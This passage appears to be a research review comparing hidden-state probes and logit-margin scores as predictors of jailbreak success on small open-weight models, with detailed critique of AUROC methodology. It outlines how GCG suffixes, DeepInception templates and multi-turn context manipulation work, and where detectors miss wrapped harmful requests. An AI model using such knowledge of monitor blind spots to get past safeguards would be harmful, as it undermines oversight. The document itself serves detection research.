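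A probe trained on jailbreak data can memorise which attacks usually succeed, much as a tagging probe can memorise each word's usual tag. A control would shuffle the success labels among prompts that use the same attack, then train a second probe on the shuffled labels. Shuffling keeps each attack's success rate, so the second probe can score well only by recognising the attack. The difference between the two probes' scores shows how well the original probe separates successes from failures within the same attack. Shuffling labels among versions of the same request would test whether the probe relies on recognising the request.

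*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to a different outcome. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a chain of thought will help the model answer directly. Copying works more often for states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. All 50 main probes beat controls with labels shuffled within each position, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B. Kirch and colleagues' data would allow the same test for attacks and requests.

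*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because assigning random tags to words doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method appeared to be the least selective probe when measured by selectivity, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels can come only from the probe and not from the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which doesn't require the same tuning.

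These objections matter less for the jailbreak version. Hidden states certainly encode which attack a prompt uses, and the control is meant to measure how much this information alone can predict.

### Attacks left out of training

Leaving an attack out of training is a harder test for the same shortcut, because a probe can't use the success rate of an attack it has never seen. Kirch and colleagues did this for the ten most successful attacks. No model except Ministral had a mean accuracy above 64% with any probe, and accuracy on individual attacks was often below 50%. They conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt, but allow that there might be a shared feature their probes could not find.

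The 50% baseline, however, makes the probes look better than they were as ready-made classifiers. Each held-out attack has 300 test prompts, one for each request. On Llama-3.2-3B, the most successful attack worked 14% of the time, or on about 42 prompts, so these test sets can't have been balanced. Always predicting failure would be right at least 86% of the time on each of them, while the probes averaged 55% to 64%.

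A probe can have low accuracy on an unfamiliar attack and still rank the prompts well. Suppose an attack succeeds on 14% of 300 requests, and a probe scores every success above every failure. Its AUROC is 1.0. If the unfamiliar wrapper also pushes all 300 scores above the threshold, the probe predicts success every time and its accuracy is 14%. Choosing a new threshold would fix this, but it would require some labelled attempts with the new attack. Kirch and colleagues report only accuracy for held-out attacks, so their results don't show whether the probes failed to transfer or only needed a new threshold.

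The same problem affects the better results on Ministral. Several attacks on that model usually succeed, so a probe that flags nearly every unfamiliar wrapper would be mostly right about those attacks.

Probes seem to transfer better to new attacks when they detect whether an attack is present than when they predict whether it will work. In *BASIS* (2026), probes on Qwen3-8B trained on any one of six types of prompt injection perfectly ranked prompts containing the other five types above prompts without an injection. These probes detected only the presence of an injection, and the injections were fairly simple, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. Luo and colleagues, whose audit includes readouts trained on success labels, limit their estimates to the prompts and model versions they tested.

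### One attack under six system prompts

A probe can't gain anything by recognising the attack if all the data come from one attack method. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, built such a data set while studying how ordinary context affects jailbreaks. They kept the wording of each attack prompt fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message.

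They call the resulting conditions operational states. One was the model's default state, and the other five came from short descriptions of personality traits, such as "You are an open person with a vivid imagination". They used greedy decoding, so random sampling could not explain differences between states. They counted a response as a success only if GPT-4 rated its harmfulness ten out of ten. This rule matched the majority of three human annotators on 92 of 100 responses.

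Changing the system prompt sometimes changed an attack's success rate by more than 50 percentage points. An attack that searches for a suffix using log-probabilities succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B in the default state and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. On Llama-3.1-8B, describing an agreeable person cut another attack's success rate from 54% to 2%. A score computed from the attack text alone could not predict these changes, but a hidden state at the end of the full prompt can also reflect the system prompt.

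For the probe, Park, Kim and colleagues ran the suffix attack on Llama-2-13B, using 50 requests in each of six states, for a total of 300 attempts. The attack succeeded on 14% of requests in the default state, and its success rate under the personality prompts ranged from 6% (agreeableness) to 38% (openness). They trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the final input token and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, each time training on four-fifths of the attempts and testing on the rest. The AUROC was 0.971 at an early layer, 0.976 at a middle one and 0.974 at a late one.

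Recognising the system prompt can't alone explain a result this high. The published success rates imply 56 successes and 244 failures, and a score based only on each state's success rate would get an AUROC of about 0.67. The probe must also distinguish between requests in the same state, and it may do that partly by remembering them. Each request appears six times, and the researchers balanced the folds by outcome but don't mention grouping by request. Without such grouping, almost every test attempt would have a copy of its request in the training data under another system prompt. If the same few requests tend to succeed in every state, remembering them could account for much of the remaining accuracy.

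The researchers also averaged the probe's output, which they call the projection, for each state and compared the average with the state's success rate. The correlation was 0.94, although they had trained the probe only on individual attempts and never on the success rates of whole states.

Even so, some correlation between average projection and success rate is almost automatic. Suppose successes have an average projection of 1 and failures an average of 0 in every state. A state where 38% of attempts succeed then averages 0.38, and one where 6% succeed averages 0.06. Any probe that separates successes from failures will show this pattern on its own data, so the correlation provides little information beyond the AUROC.

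A more informative test applied the direction learned from the personality prompts to 15 new system prompts that users had shared online, each assigning the model a role such as philosophy tutor. The AUROC was 0.890 and the correlation with success rates was 0.61. A probe trained and tested on these role prompts reached 0.943 and 0.85. The learned direction works beyond the prompts used to find it, but the researchers think the gap between the two results may come from wording that prompts in the same collection share. The attack method stayed the same, so this test does not measure transfer to new attacks.

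Park, Kim and colleagues decline to claim that the direction causes jailbreaks to succeed or fail. Their probe shows an association, and the system prompt could change the outcome through some other mechanism while also moving the hidden state along this direction. They call the direction "refusal-related", but they trained the probe on success labels. Under their rule, a vague or partial answer counts as a failed jailbreak, so a low projection doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused.

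### Requests that a final-token probe misses

All these probes use the last prompt token, which assumes that any important information from earlier in the prompt can still be read there. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested this assumption for harmful requests. He trained probes on the last token's hidden state to distinguish plain harmful prompts from benign ones, without using success labels. He then put harmful requests that the probes had not seen into jailbreak wrappers.

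| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful requests in wrappers | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Benign prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The benign prompts come from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Lowering the threshold to catch more wrapped requests would therefore also cause more false alarms, which are already common.

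For each jailbreak that the probe missed, Doda looked for the original request inside the wrapper and ran the same probe on those tokens. He could locate only 35% to 55% of the missed requests, because the others no longer appeared as the same sequence of tokens. For those he located, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998 on Llama and Mistral and 0.946 on OLMo3, while the score at the final token averaged between 0.12 and 0.17. Every located request scored above the 0.5 threshold on at least one of its own tokens and below it at the final token.

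The high scores alone are not good evidence that the hidden states show the harm clearly at the request and lose it by the end. The probe was trained only on final tokens, so it is unclear what its score means in the middle of a prompt. When Doda classified each prompt by its highest score at any token, he flagged all the jailbreaks and all the benign XSTest prompts. On Llama, the benign prompts' highest scores also averaged 0.998. A fairer comparison would put harmless requests in the same wrappers and score the tokens of those requests.

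Doda's second method provides stronger evidence. He compressed each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe how a sequence moves between a few unobserved states. One was fitted to harmful prompts and the other to benign ones, using only plain prompts from the probe's training data. A new prompt's score depends on which model better fits its sequence of hidden states. This method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral, and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. It also reduced false alarms on XSTest to between 6% and 15%.

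Some of that improvement may come from detecting wrappers, since none of the benign prompts had one. The improvement still shows that the hidden states of missed jailbreaks differ measurably from those of benign prompts.

Missed jailbreaks and benign prompts also differ at the final token. Doda measured how much of the average difference between them lies in the directions that his probe uses. The share was 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length, not far above the 1.6% expected for a random direction in Llama's hidden state, so the probe did not use most of the difference. Widening it from 64 to 1,024 dimensions barely helped on Mistral, raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. A wider probe is still trained only on plain prompts, so nothing in its training favors directions that matter only when a request has a wrapper.

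Doda's probes detect harmful requests, but he didn't record whether the models answered them. A probe that misses a jailbreak has misclassified the request's intent, and the model may still have refused the request.

### Neither a ceiling nor proof of absence

When a probe predicts success on requests and attacks that were not in its training data, the hidden states it uses must contain information related to success. This does not show that the model itself relies on that information. If the requests or attacks were in the training data, the hidden states may only identify them, and the probe may match them to the success labels it was trained on.

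A probe's failure is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes. The probe may use the wrong token, as in Doda's explanation, or its training data may lack the examples needed to learn which directions matter. Averaging over layers, as Kirch and colleagues did, could weaken a signal that is clear in only a few of them. A shifted threshold can greatly reduce accuracy without changing the ranking. In each of these cases, the hidden states could still contain the information, and a different probe on the same model might recover it.

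One probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on what can be achieved with access to hidden states. A logit summary that matches a final-token probe has matched only that probe, with its particular training data and layers. If the logit summary does better, the probe was probably a poor one, because the model computes its logits from the final layer's hidden state. A fair comparison would train both scores on the same success labels, hold out the same requests and attacks, and try the probe at several layers and token positions before using it as the reference.

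## Logit margins and hidden-state probes compared on four models

A fair comparison of the two kinds of score requires computing both on the same jailbreak attempts, including those that failed. Park and colleagues did this for 720 attempts on four models. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, tracks the logit margin as the model writes its response, and they compared it with two scores computed from hidden states. Averaged over the models, the hidden-state scores predict success better than the margin does. However, the margin predicts success better on one model, and on another it does little better than chance.

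### Twelve conditions

Park and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, four small open-weight models from 2024, against three attacks:

- GCG adds a machine-found suffix to the request.
- DeepInception puts the request inside a ready-made template about nested fictional scenes.
- Multi-turn context manipulation sends three messages that make the topic seem normal, and then the harmful request. The model's own replies to the first three become part of the context.

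Each of the twelve conditions paired one model with one attack and used 60 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The models answered with greedy decoding. Llama Guard 3 judged 285 of the 720 attempts successful, or 39.6%. The success rate was 5% for the multi-turn attack on both Llama and Mistral, and 80% for DeepInception on Mistral.

Predicting success was a secondary aim. The main product is a map on which each condition has two coordinates, one from the margin before the response and one from its mean during the response. For either margin, the coordinate is

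(mean for successful attacks − mean for all harmful attempts) / (mean for benign prompts in the same wrapper − mean for all harmful attempts)

DeepInception succeeded about equally often on Llama (55%) and Qwen (58%), but the two conditions lie 0.57 apart on the map, where 1 is the distance between the harmful and benign averages. Computing the coordinates requires success labels, and they describe whole conditions, so they can't be used to score a new attempt. The AUROCs for individual attempts are meant to show that the underlying margin carries information about outcomes.

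### The margin and its summaries

The margin at step *t* is

*S*ₜ = (mean of the ten highest compliance logits) − (mean of the ten highest refusal logits)

The compliance list has 21 entries, such as "Sure", "Here's" and "Step 1", and the refusal list has 26, such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". The software splits each phrase into tokens and ignores their order, so a bare "1" from "Step 1" counts towards compliance. A positive margin means the compliance words score higher than the refusal words.

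Park and colleagues reduce the sequence of margins to a few numbers. *S*₀ is the margin at the final prompt token, before the model has generated any tokens. The mean margin is the average over the whole response or over its first three or five steps. The crossing time is the first step at which the margin falls below zero. An early crossing predicts that the attack will fail, and a response whose margin never falls below zero gets the highest possible rank.

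*S*₀ and the margin at the first response step are nearly the same measurement, because the logits that produce the first response token also come from the final prompt position. Their average AUROCs are 0.698 and 0.699. A "first-step" margin is therefore a prediction made before the model generates any output.

Zero is a poor threshold for predicting success from the mean margin. The mean margin was positive for 263 of the 285 successes, but also for 216 of the 435 failures. If every positive mean had been taken to predict success, 55% of those predictions would have been correct.

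### Two hidden-state references

The first reference is a difference-of-means direction, which Park and colleagues computed for each model at the final prompt token and scaled to length 1. The score at step *t* is the projection of that step's hidden state onto this direction. They fixed the layer in advance at about half the model's depth (layer 16 for Llama and Mistral, 14 for Qwen and 21 for Gemma). They caution that the direction may encode harmful context as well as refusal. They also checked how closely the projection and the margin move together, which gives evidence about what the margin measures.

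The second reference is a logistic regression on hidden states. It was presumably trained on success labels, since it appears among the results for predicting success, but the paper doesn't describe the training data, which layer the hidden states came from, or how the data was split into training and test sets. Some of the testing must have been on held-out data, because a regression with thousands of input features and at most a few hundred attempts would normally reach an AUROC of 1 on its own training data, and the reported values range from 0.69 to 0.87.

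### Results by model

| Score | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before the response (*S*₀) | 0.852 | 0.555 | 0.647 | 0.738 | 0.698 |
| Mean margin, first five steps | 0.883 | 0.574 | 0.634 | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Mean margin, whole response | 0.943 | 0.551 | 0.684 | 0.796 | 0.744 |
| Direction, first step | 0.862 | 0.573 | 0.699 | 0.765 | 0.725 |
| Direction, first five steps | 0.861 | 0.588 | 0.770 | 0.793 | 0.753 |
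| Direction, whole response | 0.874 | 0.728 | 0.905 | 0.797 | 0.826 |
| Regression, first step | 0.866 | 0.717 | 0.693 | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| Regression, first five steps | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.803 |
| Regression, whole response | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

The *S*₀ and whole-response margin figures for each model are AUROCs averaged over its three attacks. The figures in the hidden-state rows are presumably averaged the same way.

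Over the whole response, the direction averages 0.826 across the four models and the mean margin averages 0.744, but the results differ widely between models. On Llama, the mean margin reaches 0.943, while the best hidden-state score is 0.874. On Gemma, the mean margin and the direction are level, so the direction's higher average comes from Mistral and Qwen.

The margin fails most clearly on Qwen. Qwen's three conditions contain 105 successes and 75 failures, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. The mean margin scores 0.551, which can't be distinguished from chance, since a score with no information would typically fall within about 0.05 of 0.5 on an average like this one. The regression scores between 0.717 and 0.751 on Qwen, depending on the window. Qwen's hidden states therefore contained information about success that these word lists did not pick up from the logits.

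### Is the reference fair?

A hidden-state score can predict jailbreak success better than a logit score for reasons unrelated to hidden-state access. Its training labels may be better, it may use more of the response, or it may have more fitted parameters.

| | Margin | Direction | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels used in fitting | None | Harmful or benign prompt | Apparently jailbreak success |
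| Time windows | First 1, 3 or 5 steps, or all | The same | The same |
| Numbers fitted | None; hand-written word lists | One fixed direction | Thousands of weights |
| Attempts per condition | 60, with 3 to 48 successes | The same | The same |
| Layer | Final output | Middle, fixed in advance | Not stated |

The margin and the direction make the fairest comparison because neither was fitted to success labels. Over the first five steps, they average 0.694 and 0.753, respectively. The regression reaches 0.803, but it uses both hidden states and success labels, so its 0.109 lead over the margin could come from either.

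The Qwen results show why the direction and the regression should be considered separately. In the first five steps, the direction scores 0.588, barely above the margin's 0.574, while the regression scores 0.730. Reading the middle layer added almost nothing until the score was also trained, apparently on outcomes. On Mistral, however, the direction beats the margin by 0.770 to 0.634 without success labels.

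Park and colleagues trained a logit classifier on success labels, using logistic regression on 13 features of the margin's path, including its minimum, maximum, spread, crossing time and number of sign changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.826 in five-fold cross-validation. The classifier's AUROC can't be compared with the direction's average over the whole response, which is also 0.826, because the classifier's figure pools attempts from all twelve conditions.

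The direction's lead over the margin grows as both use more of the response, from 0.026 at the first step to 0.059 over the first five steps and 0.082 over the whole response. On Mistral, the direction improves from 0.699 at the first step to 0.905 at the end. The researchers recorded about 64 steps per response, and by then most refusals are visible in the text.

The regression averages 0.765 at the first step, 0.803 over five steps and 0.790 over the whole response. It scores higher than the direction early and lower late, so which of the two looks like the best hidden-state score depends on the window reported.

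**Number of features.** A regression with access to all the information the direction uses should do at least as well, given enough data. On Llama, it does worse over the whole response (0.779 against 0.874), most likely because it had thousands of weights to fit and very few examples. The probe in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models respond to conflicts of values, had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples. The researchers therefore measured accuracy only on held-out data, chose the strength of the penalty on large weights in a second, inner round of cross-validation, and reran the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. The hidden-state regression on jailbreaks needs the same kind of check, with the labels shuffled within each condition.

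In other comparisons, neither supervised probes nor difference-of-means directions are consistently better. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), with 400 training examples and 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, supervised probes did better mainly on hard cases. Linear discriminant analysis, which performed almost identically to logistic regression, led the difference of means by 0.002 on 54 easy cases and by 0.117 on 22 hard ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe using the same training data and layer. On one style of medical text that differed from the training text, the difference of means was better on all four models, by 0.07 on average. Supervised probes can find a signal that the difference of means misses, but they can also learn details that don't carry over to other data. An evaluator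 who uses hidden states as a reference should therefore report results from both.

The margin's lead over the best probe on Llama is based on 41 successes, of which 33 came from DeepInception, 5 from GCG and 3 from the multi-turn attack. The average weights each attack equally, so the 3 multi-turn successes count as much as the 33 from DeepInception. If just one of those 3 had scored below 36 more of the 57 failures, the mean margin's average on Llama would have fallen to 0.874, level with the best probe.

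An ablation in the same paper illustrates how unstable such cells are. In the ablation, the multi-turn attack on Llama succeeds 7 times (11.7%), compared with 3 times in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The AUROC of the five-step margin is 0.677 in the ablation and 0.918 in the main results.

The strong result on Llama is still probably real. Under DeepInception, which has enough successes to measure it, the mean margin has an AUROC of 0.934, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.87 to 1. The paper gives no hidden-state AUROCs for single attacks, so it is unclear whether the margin beats the probes.

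Small positive classes also make detectors hard to rank in other work. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compares detectors of false answers on two small models that got only 5 to 12 of 200 trivia questions right. The 95% intervals for the AUROCs were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, and no detector was clearly ahead on either model.

Having so few successes is a bigger problem for testing a probe than for training one. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from 1 to 10 positive examples. For their five best probes, adding many negative examples raised the AUROC by about 0.05 over balanced training. But they had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for dishonesty, compared with at most 57 in any of the jailbreak conditions, and they tested on separate balanced sets. If a probe were trained on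 two successes and tested on the third, its AUROC would depend entirely on where it ranked that one attempt among the failures.

**Layer.** Fixing the direction's layer before looking at outcomes avoids a common source of inflated results. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) probes for jailbreaks of robots and other physical systems, using whichever layer had the best cross-validated accuracy on the training set. The paper acknowledges that this is not fully nested. The selected layer's accuracy is therefore likely to be somewhat too high, because luck contributed to its selection.

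A fixed layer may be a bad choice. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe on a middle layer blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts and one on an early layer 21%, each at its own threshold. Park and colleagues repeated their comparison of margin and projection at a quarter and three-quarters of the models' depth, but they don't report success AUROCs there. Their direction is thus a clean but conservative reference, since hidden states at some other layer might well predict success better. Choosing that layer fairly would take a separate set of labelled attempts.

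### Pooled and within-condition results

The AUROCs in the paper's main text pool all 720 attempts. The next table reports three scores separately for each condition. The keyword baseline looks for refusal wording and needs no logits.

| Model | Attack | Successes out of 60 | Mean margin | Crossing time | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GCG | 5 | 0.920 | 0.987 | 0.855 |
| Llama | Multi-turn | 3 | 0.977 | 0.614 | 0.649 |
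| Llama | DeepInception | 33 | 0.934 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| Mistral | GCG | 34 | 0.631 | 0.705 | 0.693 |
| Mistral | Multi-turn | 3 | 0.942 | 0.570 | 0.947 |
| Mistral | DeepInception | 48 | 0.521 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| Qwen | GCG | 46 | 0.516 | 0.519 | 0.540 |
| Qwen | Multi-turn | 24 | 0.595 | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| Qwen | DeepInception | 35 | 0.574 | 0.653 | 0.723 |
| Gemma | GCG | 20 | 0.725 | 0.629 | 0.725 |
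| Gemma | Multi-turn | 11 | 0.857 | 0.528 | 0.510 |
| Gemma | DeepInception | 23 | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.832 |
| Average of the twelve | | | 0.750 | 0.679 | 0.702 |
| All attempts pooled | | 285 of 720 | 0.758 | 0.784 | 0.748 |

The crossing time, which is when the logits turn towards refusal, is the best of the three measures when the attempts are pooled but the worst when results are averaged across conditions. Within a typical condition, looking for refusal words did slightly better than using the crossing time.

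A pooled AUROC compares every success with every failure. The 285 successes and 435 failures form 123,975 pairs, of which only 7,541, about 6%, contain two attempts from the same condition. In 77% of the pairs, the success and the failure come from different models. The pooled AUROC therefore mostly measures whether a score is higher in conditions where attacks usually succeed.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this split as an identity:

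pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same group. For the crossing time, λ is 0.06, the within-condition part is 0.68 (weighted by pairs), and the between-condition part works out to 0.79. If the crossing time had predicted success no better than chance within every condition, with all else unchanged, the pooled figure would have dropped only from 0.784 to 0.77.

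A score that gave every attempt the success rate of its condition would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within each condition, because all the attempts there would be tied. Pooled over these 720 attempts, its AUROC would be 0.80, higher than that of the crossing time or any other single logit summary.

The trained logit classifier has the same problem. Its pooled AUROC of 0.826 has a 95% interval of 0.795 to 0.856, which includes the 0.80 available from success rates alone. Its features could easily reveal the condition. Under the multi-turn attack, the margin before the response averages 12.0 on Qwen and 1.5 on Llama. Every condition also contributes attempts to both the training and test folds. The classifier may also have learned something about individual attempts, and its AUROC within each condition would show how much.

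Bulut found a more extreme case in research on reasoning models. Published work had reported that a probe could predict from the first few tokens of a chain of thought whether the final answer would be right. He reconstructed such a probe for mathematics problems and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849. He then compared only attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong answers. The AUROC fell to 0.496, about chance, because the probe had been separating hard problems from easy ones.

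Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, explain that a pooled AUROC suits a score that will rank examples from all the groups together, while an average of within-group AUROCs suits one that will be used inside each group. A company that runs one model and sees many kinds of attack has some use for comparisons between attacks, but hardly any for comparing an attempt on its own model with an attempt on someone else's. Park and colleagues say that the same raw margin means different things on Qwen and on Llama, so their map rescales it, but their pooled AUROCs use the raw values. They do describe those AUROCs as a summary over unlike conditions, and they publish the table this criticism relies on.

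Good results in every group don't guarantee a good pooled result either. In an audit of 35 uncertainty scores for one language model, Movahhedrad and colleagues found 66 comparisons in which one score beat another on all four tasks but lost under some mixture of them. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) also warns of such reversals and therefore leaves pooled AUROCs out of its headline results. Jailbreak studies should report the within-condition figures first, alongside the pooled figure and the exact mix of conditions behind it.

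### Scores that point the wrong way

Another weakness of the table of single conditions is that it doesn't show whether a higher margin went with success or failure. According to its caption, the values are oriented so that a larger AUROC means stronger separation in that condition, and none of the 72 AUROCs is below 0.5. If a higher margin went with failure in some condition, the table would show the reversed value, and a reader would think that a higher margin weakly predicted success.

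Arithmetic can recover some of the reversals. On Mistral, the *S*₀ values for the three attacks are 0.542, 0.745 and 0.737, which average 0.675, but the table by model gives 0.647. The two averages match only if the DeepInception value is 1 − 0.542 = 0.458. The mean margin on Mistral has the same discrepancy, and replacing 0.521 with 0.479 removes it. On Qwen under GCG, the mean margin must be 0.484, not 0.516.

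These three reversals are small enough to be noise, particularly on Mistral, where only 12 DeepInception attempts failed. The five-step margin might have a more serious problem. Its value for DeepInception on Mistral is given as 0.634, but the table by model fits if the true value is 0.366 (1 − 0.634). This inference is less certain, however, because the five-step averages for the other three models don't match under either orientation.

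Flipping AUROCs below 0.5 to lie above it also raises the AUROC that pure noise can reach. The widely used R package pROC detects the direction of a score from the data by default, so even randomised data give an AUROC above 0.5 on average. The *Frequently asked questions* in its documentation describe this effect and recommend setting the direction explicitly whenever resampling.

Replacing each AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value inflates the average most when successes are rare. With 3 successes and 57 failures, an uninformative score would average about 0.64 after this flipping. With 30 of each, it would average 0.56. The average over the twelve conditions here would be about 0.58, which is the right baseline for the reported averages of 0.679 and 0.702 if they were also computed with flipping.

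A score's direction can be learned from data, as long as the same data are not used for testing. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) sets directions on a separate tuning set, which was necessary for entropy because it was higher for machine-written text in some settings and lower in others. Movahhedrad and colleagues also fix the direction before evaluation. The logit margin has a natural direction, since more weight on compliance words should mean more compliance, and a table that keeps this direction would show where that assumption fails. Chen and colleagues reported their reversed AUROCs on Vicuna without flipping them, which showed why their added instruction was needed.

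The hidden-state direction also has an expected sign, since a higher projection should mean refusal, but the paper doesn't state whether it used that sign for every AUROC. If it flipped AUROCs below 0.5 for the direction but not for the margins in the same table, part of the direction's advantage would be an artefact.

### Other judges and human labels

Park and colleagues repeated the labelling with two more judges and recomputed two of the pooled AUROCs.

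| Judge | Success rate | Agreement with Llama Guard | Five-step margin | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.6% | – | 0.771 | 0.784 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33.3% | 84.3% | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 87.8% | 0.820 | 0.804 |

Both summaries remain informative under every judge, but the crossing time does better with Llama Guard's labels and the five-step margin does better with the other two sets. The differences are all 0.02 or less, too small to justify choosing one summary over the other. The paper reports no hidden-state AUROCs for the other judges, so it's unknown whether the probes' larger lead would hold with their labels. A regression trained on Llama Guard's labels would have some advantage when Llama Guard also labels the test set, because it can learn that judge's labeling patterns.

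Changing the judge matters most where successes are rare. With GPT-4o as the judge, the multi-turn attack on Llama had only two successes, too few for the researchers to place the condition on their map.

As a human check, two of the paper's authors independently sorted 240 responses into refusals or safe answers, ambiguous or partial answers, and harmful compliance. They agreed on 193 (80.4%, Cohen's kappa 0.70) and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 74 safe, 108 ambiguous and 58 harmful.

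On the 132 responses with a clear label, GPT-4o matched the humans 103 times (78%), Llama Guard 102 times (77%) and HarmBench's classifier 88 times (67%). Always answering "safe" would have matched 74 times (56%). By design, the sample contains many responses on which the automatic judges disagreed, so the judges' accuracy over all 720 attempts is probably higher.

The accuracy figures exclude the ambiguous answers, which make up 45% of the sample. The AUROCs include them, because Llama Guard had to label each of the 720 responses as either a success or a failure. When a model gives a partial answer, a margin near zero may describe the response quite well, but its effect on the AUROC still depends on which label Llama Guard assigned.

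## Whether a logit margin measures the same thing in different models

Park and colleagues treat the logit margin as a measure of how inclined a model is to refuse. The margin's AUROCs can't confirm this, because a score can predict success on one model by tracking anything that correlates with success there. Comparing models is harder still, because the margin has to measure the same property in each. The researchers address both problems using their 720 attempts on four models, checking the margin against hidden states and rescaling it so that models with very different raw margins can share one map.

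### Agreement with a hidden-state direction

If the margin tracks refusal, it should fall as the model's hidden state moves towards refusal. Park and colleagues tested this with the fixed middle-layer direction they had used to predict success. At each step from 0 (the end of the prompt) to 4, they correlated the hidden states' projections onto this direction with the margins, expecting a negative correlation. The table gives the average correlation over the five steps.

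| Model | Multi-turn | GCG | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.70 | −0.78 | −0.79 |
| Mistral | −0.17 | −0.46 | −0.14 |
| Gemma | −0.21 | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Qwen | +0.33 | −0.31 | +0.17 |

Ten of the twelve conditions have the expected sign. The agreement is strong on Llama, weak to moderate on Mistral and Gemma, and reversed on Qwen under two of the three attacks. The researchers call the Qwen reversal a known limit of using one fixed word list for all models.

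The three conditions on each model share a direction and a word list, so the twelve correlations aren't independent tests. If they were independent, and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, ten or more would be negative only about 2% of the time. With 60 attempts per condition, two unrelated scores would have a correlation beyond ±0.13 at any single step about a third of the time, so Mistral's −0.14 and −0.17 are not much evidence of a real relationship.

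For Gemma under DeepInception, the paper's main text gives the strength of the agreement as 0.50, the average of the absolute values of the five correlations. The signed average is −0.30, so at one or more of the five steps a higher margin went with a *higher* projection.

The choice of layer doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers recomputed the direction at two other layers, and found the expected sign in 10 conditions at a quarter of each model's depth and in 11 at three-quarters. Ignoring signs, Llama's average correlation was 0.55 at the early layer and 0.76 at the middle and late layers. Gemma's was highest at the late layer (0.52, against 0.37 in the middle), and Qwen's stayed around 0.3 throughout.

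### What the direction measures

Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most benign ones, so the direction may represent refusal, harmful content or a mixture of both, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

There is good evidence that directions of this kind can control refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed one by the same difference of means. Removing it from the hidden states at every layer and position made the models refuse far fewer of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Park and colleagues' study is purely observational, so it lacks such evidence for its own directions.

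However, the middle layer is a questionable place to look for refusal. Each layer of a language model has an attention module and an MLP, which both add updates to the hidden state. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well a probe on these updates separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and how far each update shifts the model's next-word scores towards refusal words. They compared 18 base models with the same models after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this. But post-training strengthened the MLPs' shift towards refusal words in all 18 pairs. After post-training, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution to this shift, up from 23%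 in the base models.

A direction taken at half depth therefore comes from a layer before most of the measured shift towards refusal, and it may well carry more information about harm than about the decision to refuse. Gemma's closer agreement at the late layer fits this, but agreement doesn't rise in the same way in Mistral and Qwen.

The token position favours Park and colleagues' reading. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers. The hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the first position, even when the model had answered it, and by whether the model refused at the second. Park and colleagues took their direction from the final prompt token, where refusal should be easier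 to find.

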